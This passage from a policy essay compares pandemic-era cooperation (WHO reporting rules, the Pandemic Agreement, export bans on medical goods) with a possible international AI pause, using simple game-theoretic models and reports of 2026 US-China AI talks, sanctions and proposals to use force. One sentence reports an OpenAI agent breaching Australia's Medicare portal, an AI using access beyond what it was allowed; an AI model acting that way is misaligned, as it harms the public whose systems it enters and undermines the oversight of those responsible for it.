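The WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health authority's website. It asked the Chinese government for details on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, later than the 24 hours that the IHR allow. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the government released it, according to an Associated Press investigation. In July 2021 the Chinese government rejected, as it was entitled to do, the WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origins, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

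South Africa followed the Regulations and suffered for it. Its scientists found the Omicron variant and reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa" for its skill in detecting variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before the bans, so the restrictions came too late to keep it out of Europe.

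A government that discovers a dangerous AI incident would face a similar choice. If it warns its rival, it may invite sanctions or lawsuits, and it reveals what its companies' models can do. The company concerned could also press it to keep quiet. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by treating governments more leniently when they report their own breaches than when inspectors find them. But too much leniency would let a government break the rules and then avoid serious penalties by confessing.

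### Bans on exporting medical goods

Governments also kept masks, ventilators and medicines for themselves. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization (WTO) had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of the pandemic. Most of the restrictions covered medical supplies, though some covered food. In March, German customs officers stopped a lorry carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland. Vaccines also ran short a year later, when India, the main supplier to the international programme for poorer countries, suspended most vaccine exports for about half a year.

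These bans were often legal too. WTO rules forbid most export restrictions but permit temporary ones that relieve a critical shortage of essential goods. Members are supposed to notify the WTO of their restrictions, but only 13 of the 46 members that had them (counting the European Union as one) had done so when the WTO checked. Unlike the WHO, the WTO can authorise a country to retaliate with tariffs, but a case usually takes more than a year, which is too long to help hospitals that urgently need masks.

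The export bans are probably the closest pandemic parallel to an AI race between states. A country gained by keeping its own masks while others continued to sell theirs, but once many countries did this, prices rose and countries without factories couldn't get enough. Lockdowns didn't set governments against each other in this way. In predicting how governments would behave under an AI agreement, the widespread use of export bans therefore deserves more weight than that of lockdowns, although officials imposed the bans in an emergency, with only days to decide.

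### New rules and an American exit

In May 2021 an independent panel that the WHO set up at its members' request recommended giving the organisation short-notice access to outbreak sites in every country. Governments did not grant this access when they amended the IHR in June 2024. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries carry out the rules but cannot punish anyone. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had accepted them. The Trump administration had rejected them in July 2025, although the United States had helped negotiate them under President Biden.

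Governments adopted a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025. In the main committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. It says explicitly that the WHO may not order countries to lock down, ban travellers or require vaccination.

Countries can't yet join the treaty because they put off the hardest part, an annex on how they will share samples of dangerous pathogens and what they will get in return. Under the outline they agreed, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries want firm guarantees of supply before they hand over samples, while richer ones want to protect their drug companies. Negotiators meant to finish the annex by May 2026 but didn't. Once the annex is finished, the treaty will still need 60 ratifications.

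The United States will not be among them soon. Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026 after the required year's notice. He had also started withdrawing in 2020, but Biden stopped it.

After a pandemic that killed millions of people, most governments signed new rules but did not accept inspections or penalties. That is discouraging for an AI pause, which would need both. The American exit is also discouraging, because any agreement on AI would have to last through several presidencies. One reason for a little more hope is that the first stage of an AI pause would need only two countries, if both wanted it, whereas the WHO's rules needed the support of nearly 200 with very different interests.

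### How the incentives differ

Governments locked down partly because their neighbours did, but a lockdown also protected the country that imposed it. Suppose that if a country's neighbours lock down, locking down is worth 8 to it and staying open is worth 5, and if they don't, locking down is worth 4 and staying open is worth 0. Locking down is then the better choice whatever the neighbours do, so the government would lock down without a treaty.

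A pause on AI achieves little if a rival continues. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other has chosen. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 10 | −6 |
| This country races | 7 | 0 |

Both countries like a joint pause best. But let q be the probability that the rival is really pausing. Pausing is then worth 10q − 6(1 − q), which comes to 16q − 6, and racing is worth 7q. Pausing is at least as good if

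16q − 6 ≥ 7q

which means that q must be at least two-thirds. A government that is 60% confident in its rival values pausing at 3.6 and racing at 4.2, so it races, even though both countries would be better off if neither did.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and information can solve it. Suppose a government is 50% confident that another country is complying, and that inspections always clear an honest country and catch half of all cheats. If the inspectors find nothing, the government's confidence rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. Even mediocre inspections can therefore help when both sides want the agreement to work.

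If racing alone is instead worth 12 and a joint pause 10, a government does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival has paused. The agreement then needs an expected penalty for cheating of at least 2, so a penalty worth 4 would be enough if half of all cheats were caught. A less trusting government needs a larger expected penalty. If it is 90% confident that its rival has paused, pausing is worth 8.4 and racing 10.8, and the expected penalty has to reach about 2.7 if only a rival that has kept the agreement would impose it.

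Between states, the penalty would have to be something like losing chip supplies or trade, or a rival resuming the race. In Gan's model of a pause, the threat of a rival resuming the race weakens over time.

The real values depend mostly on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. A government that believes any superintelligence would kill everyone should give the same very low value, say −100, to every outcome in which either country races. Pausing is then better if there is any chance that the rival will pause too. A government that expects to control its AI and gain a lasting military advantage might value racing alone at well over 12. Evidence about the danger could change that government's mind, but better inspections would not.

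Adding countries makes the assurance problem harder. If four other countries each have a 90% chance of complying, independently of one another, the chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If one country racing is enough to spoil the pause, that is just below the two-thirds chance needed in the first example.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a pause. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But the same day, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials had just held the two countries' first dialogue on AI.

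At the summit, China and the US agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but made no major breakthrough.

A week later, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a possible agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. The last item would go further than the IHR, which have no penalty for failing to report. The account also called for more countries to have a voice.

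The American aims were more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

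Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

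Xi called for China and the United States to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

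It is unclear whether the separate round of dialogue took place. An opinion article published on 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month, and neither government appeared to have published any results by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for a future pause, though it resembles the reporting half of the IHR and could fail for the same reasons. Each side would decide what to report. Even the Australian government, an American ally, learned only after three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal. A few honest warnings could still build some trust, and officials who already know whom to call will handle a crisis better.

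The two governments are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent argued that keeping American companies in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So he thinks pausing while China races would be very harmful, and he doesn't seem to expect China to pause.

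The chip restrictions could make a pause either easier or harder to negotiate. China has fewer advanced chips, so it may see a pause as a way to stop the United States from pulling further ahead, or as a way to keep China in second place. An American offer to relax the restrictions might persuade China to accept inspections, but the extra chips would give it more computing power to use if it later broke the agreement.

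### Countries outside an agreement

Even a reliable agreement between the United States and China would leave out countries that might later train frontier models. Scher and colleagues want the halt to eventually cover every country. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, partly because the United States and China would want them to. Members would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

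The draft provides for increasing pressure on countries that did not join. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could add economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would be prepared to disrupt the project.

Export controls are the strongest part of this plan because they directly limit what a country can do. Even a government that resents them can buy advanced lithography machines only from ASML. The controls work best before a country has many chips, and they are sometimes evaded, as the smuggling into China shows.

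Sanctions have a worse record. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, judged about a third of the cases they studied to be at least partly successful. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He attributed many of the others to military force. Sanctions also tend to take years. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its arsenal through two decades of UN sanctions. Sanctions may work better for AI, since a small country would be giving up models it doesn't yet have and could keep using existing ones. They would be much less likely to change the policy of a country with a large economy, such as India, and members might not want to accept the losses from imposing them.

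Another objection is that the arrangement would be unfair, because the two countries with the most advanced AI would each have a veto over the rules, and everyone else would have to accept limits they had little part in writing. India has refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds. Scher and colleagues would allow other powerful countries onto the governing council but want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. A country that felt excluded would have less reason to report what its companies were doing.

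The use of force is the most disputed part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute behind the draft, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought a war between nations would be less dangerous than a violation of the ban. This follows if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But for someone who puts that risk at a few per cent, a war with a nuclear-armed country could easily be the greater danger.

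An attack can also make a government more determined. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concluded that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret effort to build nuclear weapons. After the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made its remaining work harder to see. A bombed data centre is easier to replace than a reactor if the country still has chips, and copies of the AI model may survive elsewhere.

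Mistakes are a further risk. Suppose that intelligence agencies watch 200 large data centres outside the agreement, one of which is training a forbidden model. If their methods detect a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly flag an innocent site 5% of the time, the agencies can expect about 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones. Any single alarm would have about an 8% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but false alarms are a real problem when violations are rare and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. An alarm would justify demanding an inspection, but not launching a missile.

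Supporters of the draft can answer that a threat may never have to be carried out, because a country that knows it will lose its data centre has little reason to build one. Cyberattacks and sabotage would also kill fewer people than bombs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rival powers would sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without a treaty, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter them all. But deterrence requires each side to recognise a dangerous project in time and to know roughly what the other would attack. Without an agreed limit on training, a government might not know that a rival considered its project dangerous until the rival had attacked it.

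The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The United States and China could seek that approval together, but Russia, France and Britain can each veto it, and any of them might be the country that wants to keep training frontier AI.
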